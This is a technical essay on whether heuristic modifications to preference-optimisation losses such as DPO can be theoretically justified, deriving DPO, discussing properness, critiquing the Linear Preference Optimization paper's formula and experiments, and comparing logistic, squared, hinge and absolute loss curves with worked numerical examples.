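# Can heuristic changes to preference-optimisation losses be justified by theory?

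## Preference pairs, the DPO loss and what "justified" can mean

Preference optimisation trains a language model to favour the kind of response that people pick when they compare two. It usually comes after the model has learned to follow instructions. The training data consists of preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Sometimes a human marks the responses, but in most of the popular datasets a strong language model now does it, and in some nobody compares the responses at all. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how the developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took the chosen responses from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion.

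The older way to use such pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), takes two steps. Developers first train a reward model to score chosen responses above rejected ones. They then have the language model generate new responses and use reinforcement learning to train it towards those that score well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which aims at the same solution with a single loss on a fixed set of pairs. DPO needs no separate reward model, and its loss is called an offline objective because training samples no new responses. In the paper's tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm.

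DPO was soon used to train models such as Zephyr, Tülu 3 and Llama 3 Instruct, and many modified losses followed. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into four branches. Some of the modifications are newly derived, but many are heuristic. A developer adds an offset inside the loss, replaces the logistic curve with a straight line, penalises any fall in the chosen response's probability, or blocks part of the gradient, and keeps the change because the results improve. Whether theory can justify such a change after the fact depends on what counts as a justification. The original loss came with a full derivation, so it is a good place to work that out.

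### From preferences to a loss

The derivation needs a model of how people choose. The Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, gives every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

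If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same number to every reward for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, and DPO depends on this property.

Next comes the goal. RLHF looks for a policy $\pi$ (reinforcement learning's word for a rule that picks actions, here the language model as a distribution over responses) that maximises

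$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which training starts. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses sampled from the trained model, and $\beta>0$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards responses for which the learned reward is no longer accurate, or produce only a handful of high-scoring answers.

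This goal has an exact solution. Flip the sign, divide by $\beta$, and the task becomes to minimise the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-r/\beta$. Now define the normaliser $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, which makes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

a proper probability distribution. In these terms the quantity to minimise is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. So $\pi^*$ is the optimum: take the reference model and multiply each response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

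A toy case makes this concrete. Suppose that only three responses exist, and $\beta=1$.

| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Optimal probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.200 | 0.529 | 0.973 |
| B | 1 | 0.300 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| C | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |

The last column holds the log of the optimal probability over the reference probability. Its entries are not the rewards, but they sit exactly 1 apart, as the rewards do. (B is also worth a glance. It beats C in a comparison, yet the optimal model gives it slightly less probability than the reference model did, because A gains so much.)

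That pattern is general. Solving the formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a pair and cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between their rewards. This leaves the probability of a human preference written entirely in terms of two language models.

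Some shorthand will save space from here on. For a pair with chosen response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, write

$$s_w=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)},\qquad s_l=\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},\qquad m=s_w-s_l.$$

The two log-ratios record how far training has moved each response, and $m$ is the margin between them. Maximum likelihood, which means choosing the model that makes the recorded labels most probable, then gives the DPO loss for one pair:

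$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta m)=\log\big(1+e^{-\beta m}\big).$$

The DPO loss has slope $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ with respect to the margin $m$. A gradient step therefore raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one with equal weight, and this weight shrinks as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues report that the language model could degenerate when they tried a naive version in which the weight did not shrink.

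### One pair with numbers

For example, a prompt asks why the sky is blue. The chosen response explains how air scatters sunlight, while the rejected one claims that the sky reflects the sea. A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for each token (a word or piece of a word), so the log of that probability is a large negative number. If the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −42 and the rejected one −38, then at the start of training the wrong answer is $e^4$, or about 55, times as probable as the right one.

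Before training, the trained model and the reference model are the same, so $s_w=s_l=m=0$ and the loss is $\log 2\approx 0.693$. Set $\beta=0.1$, and suppose that some training moves the log-probabilities to −40 and −41. Then:

- $s_w=-40-(-42)=2$
- $s_l=-41-(-38)=-3$
- $m=2-(-3)=5$, so $\beta m=0.5$ and $\sigma(0.5)\approx 0.62$
- the loss is $-\log 0.62\approx 0.47$, and the weight on the next gradient step has dropped from 0.050 to 0.038

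The model now gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. This took a margin above 4 because the right answer began 4 behind. At a margin of 3, the rewards implied by DPO would already rank the pair correctly, but the model would still give the wrong answer a higher probability.

If training had instead moved the log-probabilities to −45 and −46, the log-ratios would be $s_w=-3$ and $s_l=-8$. The margin would still be 5 and the loss 0.47, but the good answer would be about twenty times less likely than before training. DPO's loss depends only on the margin, so it cannot distinguish these two outcomes.

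### What the derivation takes for granted

Three assumptions carry the argument from "minimise this loss" to "obtain the best policy".

The first assumption is that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. This implies that if most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, then most must prefer A to C. A group of labellers with differing preferences can violate this. Pairs made from a large model's response and a small model's response also fit the assumption awkwardly, because no one chose between the two responses and so there is no choice probability to model.

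DPO's link between a loss on policies and a loss on rewards holds even if the Bradley-Terry assumption fails. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, make no assumption about where preferences come from. They consider losses of the form $f(\beta m)$, which include DPO as the case where $f$ is logistic. They prove that the policy with the lowest loss is the optimal KL-regularised policy for whichever reward function minimises the same $f$ applied to reward differences. If Bradley-Terry does hold, the logistic loss also recovers the *true* reward, up to a constant for each prompt. Without it, one gets the best policy for some reward, and has to ask separately whether that reward is any good. Tang and colleagues also point out that maximising a reward presupposes that responses can be ranked in a single order from worst to best.

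The second assumption is that the policy class, the set of distributions the model can represent, contains the optimum. The appendix to the DPO paper optimises over every possible distribution, but a real network has a fixed number of parameters and may be unable to represent the optimum. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that if the policy class does not contain the optimum, the result depends on how often each pair occurs in the data.

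The third concerns the data. The algebra requires the reference model to give every response a probability above zero, and training also requires the pairs to cover the responses that matter. In the toy table, if the dataset compares B with C but never includes A, the loss fixes only the gap between the log-ratios of B and C, however many labels are collected. The probability of A could be 0.01 or 0.95 and the loss would be the same. The original objective does constrain A, because its KL penalty averages over whatever the trained model would generate, including A. An offline objective is computed only on the responses in the dataset, and Tang and colleagues find that its constraint on the model generally differs from the KL penalty it came from.

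The DPO paper's recipe reduces the problem by drawing both responses of each pair from the reference model. In practice, developers reuse public datasets that other models produced. For that case, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning the starting model on the chosen responses, so that the reference model is at least closer to the data.

### Four senses of "justified"

When researchers call a loss principled, or theoretically grounded, they can mean at least four things:

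1. Derivation: the loss follows from a stated goal or a stated model of how people choose.
2. Properness: with unlimited data, the loss is lowest at the true preference probabilities.
3. An error bound: with a finite number of pairs, some of them mislabelled or badly spread, the result provably lies within a known distance of the best one.
4. Training dynamics: the gradient steps provably move the probabilities of the responses in the intended directions.

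DPO has a derivation, but it justifies the loss only as far as its starting goal is justified, and people can reasonably choose other goals. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes that a loss should have an adjustable parameter that moves the policy between the reference model and the policy that fits human preferences, with sensible compromises in between. DPO fails the strong form of that criterion. The paper concedes that whether this matters may depend on the application, which seems right.

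The definition of a proper loss goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. Let $p$ be the true probability that people prefer the first response, let $q$ be the probability that the model predicts, and let $L(p,q)$ be the average loss when labels arrive with probability $p$. The loss is proper if $L(p,q)\ge L(p,p)$ for every $p$ and $q$, so that no prediction has a lower average loss than the true probability. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $q=p$. A margin is not a probability, so one also needs a link function to convert between the two. *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) uses the name "composite loss" for the combination of a loss and a link function.

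For DPO the link is $q=\sigma(\beta m)$ and the average loss on a pair is $-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$. Its slope with respect to $\beta m$ is $q-p$, which is zero exactly when $q=p$, so the loss is strictly proper. If 80% of people prefer the scattering explanation, the best margin at $\beta=0.1$ is $\log(0.8/0.2)/0.1\approx 13.9$, and we can recover the 80% from that margin. The linear loss $-m$ has average $(1-2p)\,m$, which decreases without bound as $m$ grows whenever $p$ is above one half. Minimising it pushes the margin towards infinity whether 51% of people agree or 99%, so we can't recover the strength of the preference from the margin.

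Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DPO Unchained* that requiring a loss to be derivable and proper rules out very few losses. They treat DPO as resting on two separate foundations, the Bradley-Terry model of choice and Savage's theory of losses, and generalise both. Their main theorem takes any strictly increasing curve, convex or not (applied to the negative of the margin, so that the loss falls as the margin grows), and any strictly increasing function from real numbers to probabilities, and constructs a strictly proper loss that connects them. On their reading, designers need not worry about the choice model, since every admissible one fits.

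The theorem is sound, but it gives only limited support to any particular loss. A proper loss for a two-way comparison has two halves, one for each outcome, and the theorem matches the designer's curve to one of them. Training on preference pairs applies the same curve to both outcomes, with the sign of the margin reversed. The two losses are the same when the halves mirror each other, as they do for DPO, but otherwise they can differ. For example, the straight line is strictly increasing, so the theorem covers it, yet its loss on pairs has no finite minimum, as the sum above shows. The theorem also covers nearly every increasing curve, so it cannot be evidence for one over another. To favour one, someone would have to show that its matching choice model describes the actual labellers.

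Properness also guarantees little about the data that developers have. Most preference datasets hold one label per pair. If that label is fitted in isolation, the DPO loss is lowest at an infinite margin, as it would be if everyone agreed, and for a pair on which people split 80 to 20, the label will point the wrong way one time in five. A model that generalises across pairs can average out some of this error, but properness alone does not guarantee that it will. *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation* (2019) needs assumptions beyond strict properness to show that the estimates converge on the truth as data accumulate, and bounding the error at a given sample size takes further work. Mislabelled data add to the difficulty, and *Composite Binary Losses* includes a proof that no convex proper loss, including DPO's, is robust to randomly flipped labels.

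The derivation also does not determine how the probabilities change during training. It is consistent with the second outcome for the blue-sky pair, where the margin grew while the good answer became twenty times less likely. The same pattern occurs in real training. Lambert describes the probabilities of both responses falling under DPO, with the rejected one falling further, an effect now called likelihood displacement.

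Conversely, a loss can have the desired training dynamics without following from any model of choice between two responses. One example is training the language model only to reproduce the chosen responses. A small enough gradient step on a pair is then certain to raise the chosen response's probability. But with unlimited data, the loss's minimum reproduces how often each response appears as the chosen one, not how strongly people prefer it. Rafailov and colleagues used this method as a baseline, and in the summarisation tests it did not improve significantly on the model it started from.

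## One heuristic redesign in detail: Linear Preference Optimization

Linear Preference Optimization (LPO) combines an offset, a straight-line loss, a penalty for lowering the chosen response's probability and a blocked gradient in one formula. In *Linear Preference Optimization*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) give a reason for each part and report good results. They don't derive the whole formula from a stated goal or from a model of how people choose, so LPO starts without the first kind of justification described in the previous section.

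Wang and colleagues begin their case against DPO with its gradient. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024) argues that DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises the probability of chosen ones. This claim is about the probabilities themselves, whereas DPO's equal weights apply to log-probabilities. The paper's analysis is theoretical and leaves experiments to future work. Wang and colleagues adopt it and conclude that DPO needlessly drives rejected responses down to extremely low probabilities.

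They also object to likelihood displacement, which they describe as common in practice and harmful to the model. They would prefer the likelihood of the chosen response to rise slightly while that of the rejected one falls. Their other objections are that DPO puts no limit on the margin and is sensitive to poor or ambiguous pairs.

### The formula and where its parts come from

LPO first divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response. If the chosen response has $n_w$ tokens and the rejected one $n_l$, then

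$$\bar s_w=\frac{s_w}{n_w},\qquad \bar s_l=\frac{s_l}{n_l},\qquad \bar m=\bar s_w-\bar s_l,$$

and the loss for one pair is

$$L_{\mathrm{LPO}}=2\beta\left|\bar m-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right|+\lambda\max(0,-\bar s_w).$$

The first term falls linearly until the margin reaches $1/(2\beta)$, then rises. The second term is zero as long as the chosen response is at least as probable as it was under the reference model. Here $\beta$ sets the offset and the slope, and no longer represents the strength of a KL penalty.

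Wang and colleagues introduced the absolute value to replace DPO's logistic curve. DPO's slope depends on the margin, and therefore on both log-ratios, which they see as an unwanted coupling between the two responses. The absolute loss has the same slope, $2\beta$, at every margin below the offset. This removes only part of the coupling, because the sign of the slope still depends on which side of the offset the margin is on.

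The LPO paper credits two earlier losses for the offset. One is Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that they worried DPO regularises too weakly and may produce a model that always gives the same answer. IPO penalises the squared distance between the margin and a constant, which *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) writes as $1/(2\tau)$. LPO keeps that constant, with $\beta$ in place of $\tau$, but penalises the absolute distance instead of the squared distance. The other loss comes from *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024), where the offset is larger for pairs with a larger difference in reward. LPO instead uses the same target margin for every pair.

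The penalty follows DPO-Positive, a 2024 loss by Pal and colleagues that also penalises a fall in the chosen response's probability. The division by length comes from *SimPO* (2024), which uses a response's average log-probability per token as its reward, without a reference model. LPO keeps the reference model and averages the log-ratios instead.

Averaging breaks the step in DPO's derivation where the normaliser $Z(x)$ cancels. Dividing each log-ratio by the length of its response also divides that response's copy of $\log Z(x)$, so the two copies cancel only if the responses are equally long. Even with a logistic loss and no offset or penalty, LPO would therefore not have DPO's link to the KL-regularised objective.

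The blue-sky pair from the previous section shows how the parts interact. Suppose the chosen response has 20 tokens and the rejected one has 15. With the paper's settings of $\beta=0.2$ and a penalty weight of 10, the offset is 2.5. (The settings table calls the penalty weight $\gamma$, but the loss has no $\gamma$, so it is presumably $\lambda$.) Before training, the margin is zero and the loss is 1.

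| Outcome of training | $\bar s_w$ | $\bar s_l$ | $\bar m$ | Absolute term | Penalty | LPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen up, rejected down | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Both down | −0.15 | −0.53 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 1.50 | 2.35 |

DPO's loss was 0.47 for both outcomes. LPO's loss differs clearly between them, but only because of the penalty. The absolute term on its own slightly favours the bad outcome, because the rejected response is shorter and so its fall is larger per token.

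The offset is also much larger than it looks, because it is measured per token. A margin of 2.5 per token is a total margin of 50 for two responses of 20 tokens each, or 500 for two responses of 200. IPO does not divide by length, so the same constant there would set a target of 2.5 in total.

### Separate coefficients for the two responses

Wang and colleagues then split the loss in two so that they can push the two responses at different rates. Write $\mathrm{sg}(\cdot)$ for gradient detaching, which leaves a term's value alone but treats it as a constant when the software computes gradients. The two halves are

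$$L_w=r_1\cdot 2\beta\left|\bar s_w-\mathrm{sg}(\bar s_l)-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\right|+\lambda\max(0,-\bar s_w),$$

$$L_l=r_2\cdot 2\beta\left|\mathrm{sg}(\bar s_w)-\bar s_l-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\right|+\lambda\max(0,-\mathrm{sg}(\bar s_w)),$$

and the full loss is

$$L=\frac{2}{r_1+r_2}\,\big(r_1L_w+r_2L_l\big).$$

Only the chosen response receives a gradient from $L_w$, and only the rejected one from $L_l$. The penalty in $L_l$ is fully detached, so it changes only the reported loss. The paper presents the technique as a straight-through estimator, which passes gradients through discrete steps such as rounding. LPO has no discrete steps and uses only the estimator's detach operation.

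The coefficients $r_1$ and $r_2$ appear twice, once inside each half and again in the sum, so the absolute terms push on the two responses in the ratio $r_1^2$ to $r_2^2$. Wang and colleagues fix $r_1$ at 1 and choose $r_2$ for each task. For general tasks they use $r_2=2.0$, which, if the code follows the printed formula, pushes the rejected response down four times as hard as it pushes the chosen one up. That is a strange choice for a method meant to correct DPO's excessive suppression of rejected responses, although the penalty shifts the balance back towards the chosen response whenever that response falls below its starting probability. For maths they use $r_2=0.2$, which makes the push on the rejected response 1/25 as strong as the push on the chosen one.

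Because the factor $2/(r_1+r_2)$ scales both terms, lowering $r_2$ from 2.0 to 0.2 also makes the push on the chosen response 2.5 times as strong. Wang and colleagues plot training runs in which a higher $r_2$ makes rejected responses fall faster and chosen ones rise more slowly, and they take this as confirming their analysis. But the shared factor would by itself produce some of the slower rise.

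The paper also makes a sign error in the slope of the loss with respect to $\bar s_w$, which it prints as $-2\beta\,\mathrm{sgn}(\bar m-1/(2\beta))$, plus $\lambda$ when $\bar s_w$ is negative. Both terms should have the opposite sign, because the printed signs would make gradient descent lower the probability of the chosen response when the margin is too small. The ratio of slopes used later in the paper is correct, and training software computes gradients from the loss itself, so the misprint need not have affected any result. Version 2 of the paper, dated 25 August 2025, still contains both the sign error and the doubled coefficients.

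*AdaDPO*, a 2026 method, also weights the two responses separately and is motivated by the same criticism of DPO's gradient. It too uses detached coefficients, but computes them for each pair from the model's own probabilities, so nobody has to pick an $r_2$ for each task.

### The experiments

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 290,000 examples from Infinity-Instruct, a public instruction dataset. They then trained one version of this starting model with DPO and another with LPO, on two sets of general preference pairs. The first, Infinity-Preference, is a cleaner dataset in which the chosen and rejected responses differ only subtly. For the second, they took 10,000 further examples from Infinity-Instruct, used the dataset's own answers as the chosen responses and sampled the rejected ones from the starting model.

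GPT-4 judged the general tests, MT-Bench and AlignBench. MT-Bench has about 80 multi-turn questions, which *SP^2DPO* (2026) describes as graded from 1 to 10 at each turn and then averaged. AlignBench tests models in Chinese. The maths experiments used a separate set of preference pairs and tested the model on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, with no worked examples in the prompt.

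| Preference pairs | Test | Starting model | DPO | LPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity-Preference | MT-Bench | 7.65 | 8.20 | 8.16 |
| Infinity-Preference | AlignBench | 6.14 | 6.34 | 6.36 |
| Infinity-Instruct, sampled rejections | MT-Bench | 7.65 | 7.63 | 8.02 |
| Infinity-Instruct, sampled rejections | AlignBench | 6.14 | 5.85 | 6.05 |
| Maths pairs | GSM8K | 84.15 | 82.34 | 88.86 |

On the cleaner data, LPO and DPO perform about equally. DPO's MT-Bench lead of 0.04 amounts to about six points in total over some 160 graded answers. *SimPO* warns that MT-Bench separates methods poorly and that minor differences on it may be random, and *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (2025) reports that the same model often gets different scores on the same item. The two losses differ more within individual categories. LPO scores 8.1 on first-turn reasoning questions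 against DPO's 6.4, but does worse on extracting information from text.

On the second dataset, LPO scores higher than DPO by 0.39 on MT-Bench and 0.20 on AlignBench. But its AlignBench score of 6.05 is below the starting model's 6.14, so LPO made the model slightly worse on that test, though less so than DPO did. This doesn't fit the paper's claim of consistent gains across datasets. Some percentages in the text also don't match the tables. For example, a rise from 6.14 to 6.36 on AlignBench is given as 2.24%, but it is 3.6%.

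The most striking result is in maths, where LPO gains 4.7 points on the starting model and also passes Qwen2.5-Instruct, the developers' own instruction-tuned release, which scores 87.19. GSM8K answers are right or wrong, so inconsistent judging can't explain LPO's 6.5-point lead over DPO, but the number of training passes might explain part of it. When Wang and colleagues repeated the maths set-up and scored the models after each pass over the data, DPO did best after the first pass and dropped below the starting model only after the second, while LPO kept improving until the third. DPO's reported score of 82.34 is below the starting model's, which suggests that it comes from a late pass. Wang and colleagues also note that DPO usually needs early stopping. Their pass-by-pass scores are decent evidence that LPO tolerates longer training, but 6.5 points probably overstates its lead over a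 DPO run stopped at the right time.

The speech experiments did not include a DPO run, so they show that LPO can improve on a fine-tuned model but not whether DPO would have done the same. After LPO training, a text-to-speech model's rating for emotional expression rose from 4.23 to 4.60 out of 5, while its stability rating fell from 5 to 4.97. In speech recognition, error rates fell from 3.87% to about 3.6% on a Chinese benchmark and from 7.2% to between 6.7% and 7.0% on an English one.

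### Why the scores don't single out a cause

LPO borrows from four earlier losses, but Wang and colleagues don't compare it with any of them. Their only baseline is DPO, which they ran only at its customary $\beta$ of 0.1. A single value is a narrow test because changing $\beta$ alters the size of the update as well as the trade-off it is supposed to control. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows that the gradient at the start of training is proportional to $\beta$. Wang and colleagues also list the learning rate and batch size for LPO but not for DPO.

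LPO, by contrast, got some tuning: the paper tests four values of $r_2$ on MT-Bench and four on GSM8K. These benchmarks also supply the main scores, and the paper mentions no separate data for choosing between the values. Picking the best of four runs on the test itself inflates the winner's score, by an amount that depends on how much scores vary from run to run. The paper reports no repeats with different random seeds, so no one can estimate that variation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which studies a different training method, ran three seeds and found that scores on single benchmarks varied far more between seeds than the average over seven benchmarks did.

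The coefficient $r_2$ is also the only part of the loss that the authors vary by itself. They never remove the penalty, restore the logistic curve, move the offset or undo the division by length while keeping everything else fixed. If LPO really is better at maths, the improvement might come entirely from the penalty or from the weak push on rejected responses.

The claim of robustness to noise also needs care. Wang and colleagues call the second general dataset noisy because its pairs are of lower quality, and they say its chosen and rejected responses are *easier* to tell apart. They did not reverse any labels. A method can handle easy, repetitive pairs well and still fail when one label in five is wrong.

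The experiments leave a separate theoretical question for each part of the loss. One is whether the margin still measures the strength of a preference when a straight line replaces the logistic curve. Another is whether the offset changes which model is best or only how far training has to go, and whether it matters if training never gets there. The penalty protects the chosen response relative to the reference model, but it may make the model fit the preferences less well. If detaching only changes how fast the probabilities of the two responses move, it shouldn't alter the best solution, yet the experiments needed values of $r_2$ ten times apart for two kinds of task.

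## The shape of the loss: logistic, squared, hinge and absolute

LPO replaces DPO's logistic curve with an absolute value. Predicting which of two responses people prefer is an ordinary classification problem, and statisticians were choosing between such curves for classification long before anyone trained a language model. They needed these curves because the number of wrong predictions is hard to minimise directly. It jumps when a margin changes sign and stays flat everywhere else, so its gradient can't guide training. The usual remedy is to minimise a smoother curve that falls as the margin grows. Tang and colleagues point out that several preference losses are textbook curves of this kind, with the margin $m$ in place of a classifier's score.

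Their family contains losses of the form $f(\beta m)$, where $f$ slopes downwards at zero. With $v=\beta m$, they list six examples:

| Curve | $f(v)$ | Preference method | What happens at large margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-v})$ | DPO | keeps falling towards zero |
| Squared | $(v-1)^2$ | IPO | rises again after $v=1$ |
| Hinge | $\max(0,1-v)$ | SLiC | stays at zero after $v=1$ |
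| Exponential | $e^{-v}$ | none | keeps falling towards zero |
| Truncated quadratic | $\max(0,1-v)^2$ | none | stays at zero after $v=1$ |
| Savage | $1/(1+e^{v})^2$ | none | keeps falling towards zero |

LPO's absolute term belongs here too. It equals $\lvert 2v-1\rvert$, if $m$ stands for the margin per token.

Some details differ from the original methods. The squared loss in the table has its minimum at $m=1/\beta$, whereas IPO's own target is half that, so a value of $\beta$ from one paper may not carry over to another. SLiC originally had no reference model. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, give its formula as a hinge on raw log-probabilities, plus a term that favours a high probability for the chosen response. Tang and colleagues leave that term out. (They also call all six curves convex, but the Savage loss levels off at 1 for very negative margins, which a convex falling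 curve can't do.)

### A push and a pull

At the start of training every margin is zero. While margins remain small, a Taylor expansion describes any smooth member of the family:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(\beta m)]\approx f(0)+f'(0)\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}[m]+\tfrac12 f''(0)\,\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[m^2].$$

The term in $m$ is the preference term, and it pushes margins up because $f'(0)$ is negative. The term in $m^2$ is the regularising term. It grows as a margin moves away from zero in either direction, so it pulls the model back towards the reference model.

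Completing the square turns the sum into a squared loss with $\beta$ multiplied by $f''(0)/|f'(0)|$. For the logistic curve, $f'(0)=-\tfrac12$ and $f''(0)=\tfrac14$, so the factor is one half. DPO therefore initially behaves like the squared loss with half the $\beta$, and needs a larger $\beta$ for the same regularisation.

The hinge and absolute losses are linear near zero, so $f''(0)=0$ and no pull holds a margin back until it reaches the kink. In LPO with $\beta=0.2$, the kink is at a margin of 2.5 per token, so LPO's first term may be effectively linear for much of a training run.

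The regularising term would have the same gradient as the KL penalty if the pairs came from the model being trained. Tang and colleagues find that, with a fixed dataset, the two agree closely when the trained model is near the reference model but can differ when it is further away.

The loss curves differ at large margins. With three possible responses and labels that never disagreed, the logistic, exponential and Savage losses made the model give the best response every time, even at $\beta=1$. The squared, hinge and truncated quadratic losses kept it closer to the reference model.

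The results on real summarisation data were less dramatic. Tang and colleagues used a preference model with 11 billion parameters to label all the pairs and judge the results. They trained with each loss at a range of $\beta$ values for 20,000 steps and scored the models every 2,000 steps. All six losses reached a similar peak win rate, at a similar KL divergence from the starting model, and then got worse. The main difference was the best $\beta$, which was about 1 for the squared and truncated quadratic losses and nearer 10 for most of the others. In a separate test that kept the original human labels and used PaLM 2 as the judge, the losses again performed roughly equally, and the choice of $\beta$ mattered more than the choice of loss. This is good evidence that no loss can reach a much higher win rate than the rest, but weaker evidence about how easily a developer can find the peak and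 stop there.

### Why near-certain preferences are a problem for DPO

IPO's designers objected to how the logistic loss behaves when every label for a pair favours the same response. As *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) explains, the Bradley-Terry model can produce a preference probability of 1 only if the gap between the rewards is infinite. In DPO's formula for the optimal policy, an infinite gap gives the rejected response a probability of zero whatever the value of $\beta$, so $\beta$ no longer keeps the model near the reference model. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) summarises the complaint as overfitting to the dataset and neglecting the KL term.

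Labels can be unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer the scattering explanation of the blue sky, three labellers will all choose it about half the time, since $0.8^3\approx0.51$. With one label per pair, every pair looks unanimous. RLHF has some protection because it puts a separate reward model between the labels and the policy. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* calls this reward model an important source of regularisation, and DPO removes it.

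IPO changes the goal. It maximises the probability that the model's response beats one drawn from a fixed distribution $\mu$, minus a KL penalty of strength $\tau$. The optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp\!\Big(\tfrac1\tau\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\,[p(y\succ y')]\Big).$$

This has the same form as before, with an average preference probability in place of the reward. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the log-ratios of two responses cannot differ by more than $1/\tau$, even if every labeller agrees.

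The case of two responses shows where the target of $1/(2\tau)$ in IPO's squared loss comes from. Let $\mu$ pick each response half the time, and let a fraction $p$ of people prefer the first. Against an opponent drawn from $\mu$, the first response wins with probability $\tfrac12p+\tfrac14$, because half the time it faces itself and a tie counts as half a win. The second wins with probability $\tfrac12(1-p)+\tfrac14$. The difference is $p-\tfrac12$, so the optimal margin is $(p-\tfrac12)/\tau$. The squared loss is minimised at the same margin, because each label sets a target of $+1/(2\tau)$ if it favours the first response and $-1/(2\tau)$ if it favours the second, and the average target is $(2p-1)/(2\tau)$. IPO's derivation is therefore as complete as DPO's, though it starts from a different goal.

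*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises IPO for setting the same target for every pair, which strengthens the push on pairs with a weak preference and weakens it on pairs with a strong one. The target is the same for each individual label, but conflicting labels lower the average target, and a model that generalises across similar pairs can learn from that average.

IPO's target is also relative to the reference model, so a model can have zero IPO loss and still rank a pair wrongly, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* proves. In the blue-sky example, the right answer began 4 behind in log-probability. With a target of 2.5, IPO's loss reaches zero when the right answer is still 1.5 behind, which makes the wrong answer about 4.5 times as likely as the right one. Like DPO, IPO constrains only the margin, not either probability on its own.

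### What each curve learns from divided labels

Suppose a fraction $p$ of the labels for a pair favour response A and the rest favour B. A label for B reverses the pair, so its margin is $-m$, and the average loss is $p\,f(\beta m)+(1-p)\,f(-\beta m)$. The margins below come from minimising this average by hand, not from the papers. They use $\beta=0.2$, a target of $c=1/(2\beta)=2.5$ for every loss except the logistic, and no penalty terms.

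| Share preferring A | Logistic: $\log\frac{p}{1-p}\big/\beta$ | Squared: $c(2p-1)$ | Absolute: $c\cdot\mathrm{sign}(2p-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.20 | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 2.03 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 10.99 | 2.00 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 22.98 | 2.45 | 2.5 |
| 100% | infinite | 2.50 | 2.5 |

The labels act as targets, some at $+2.5$ and some at $-2.5$. A squared loss is lowest at their mean, which moves smoothly with $p$. An absolute loss is lowest at their median, the more common of the two values. The hinge is lowest at the same point as the absolute loss, except that with unanimous labels any margin of 2.5 or more minimises it.

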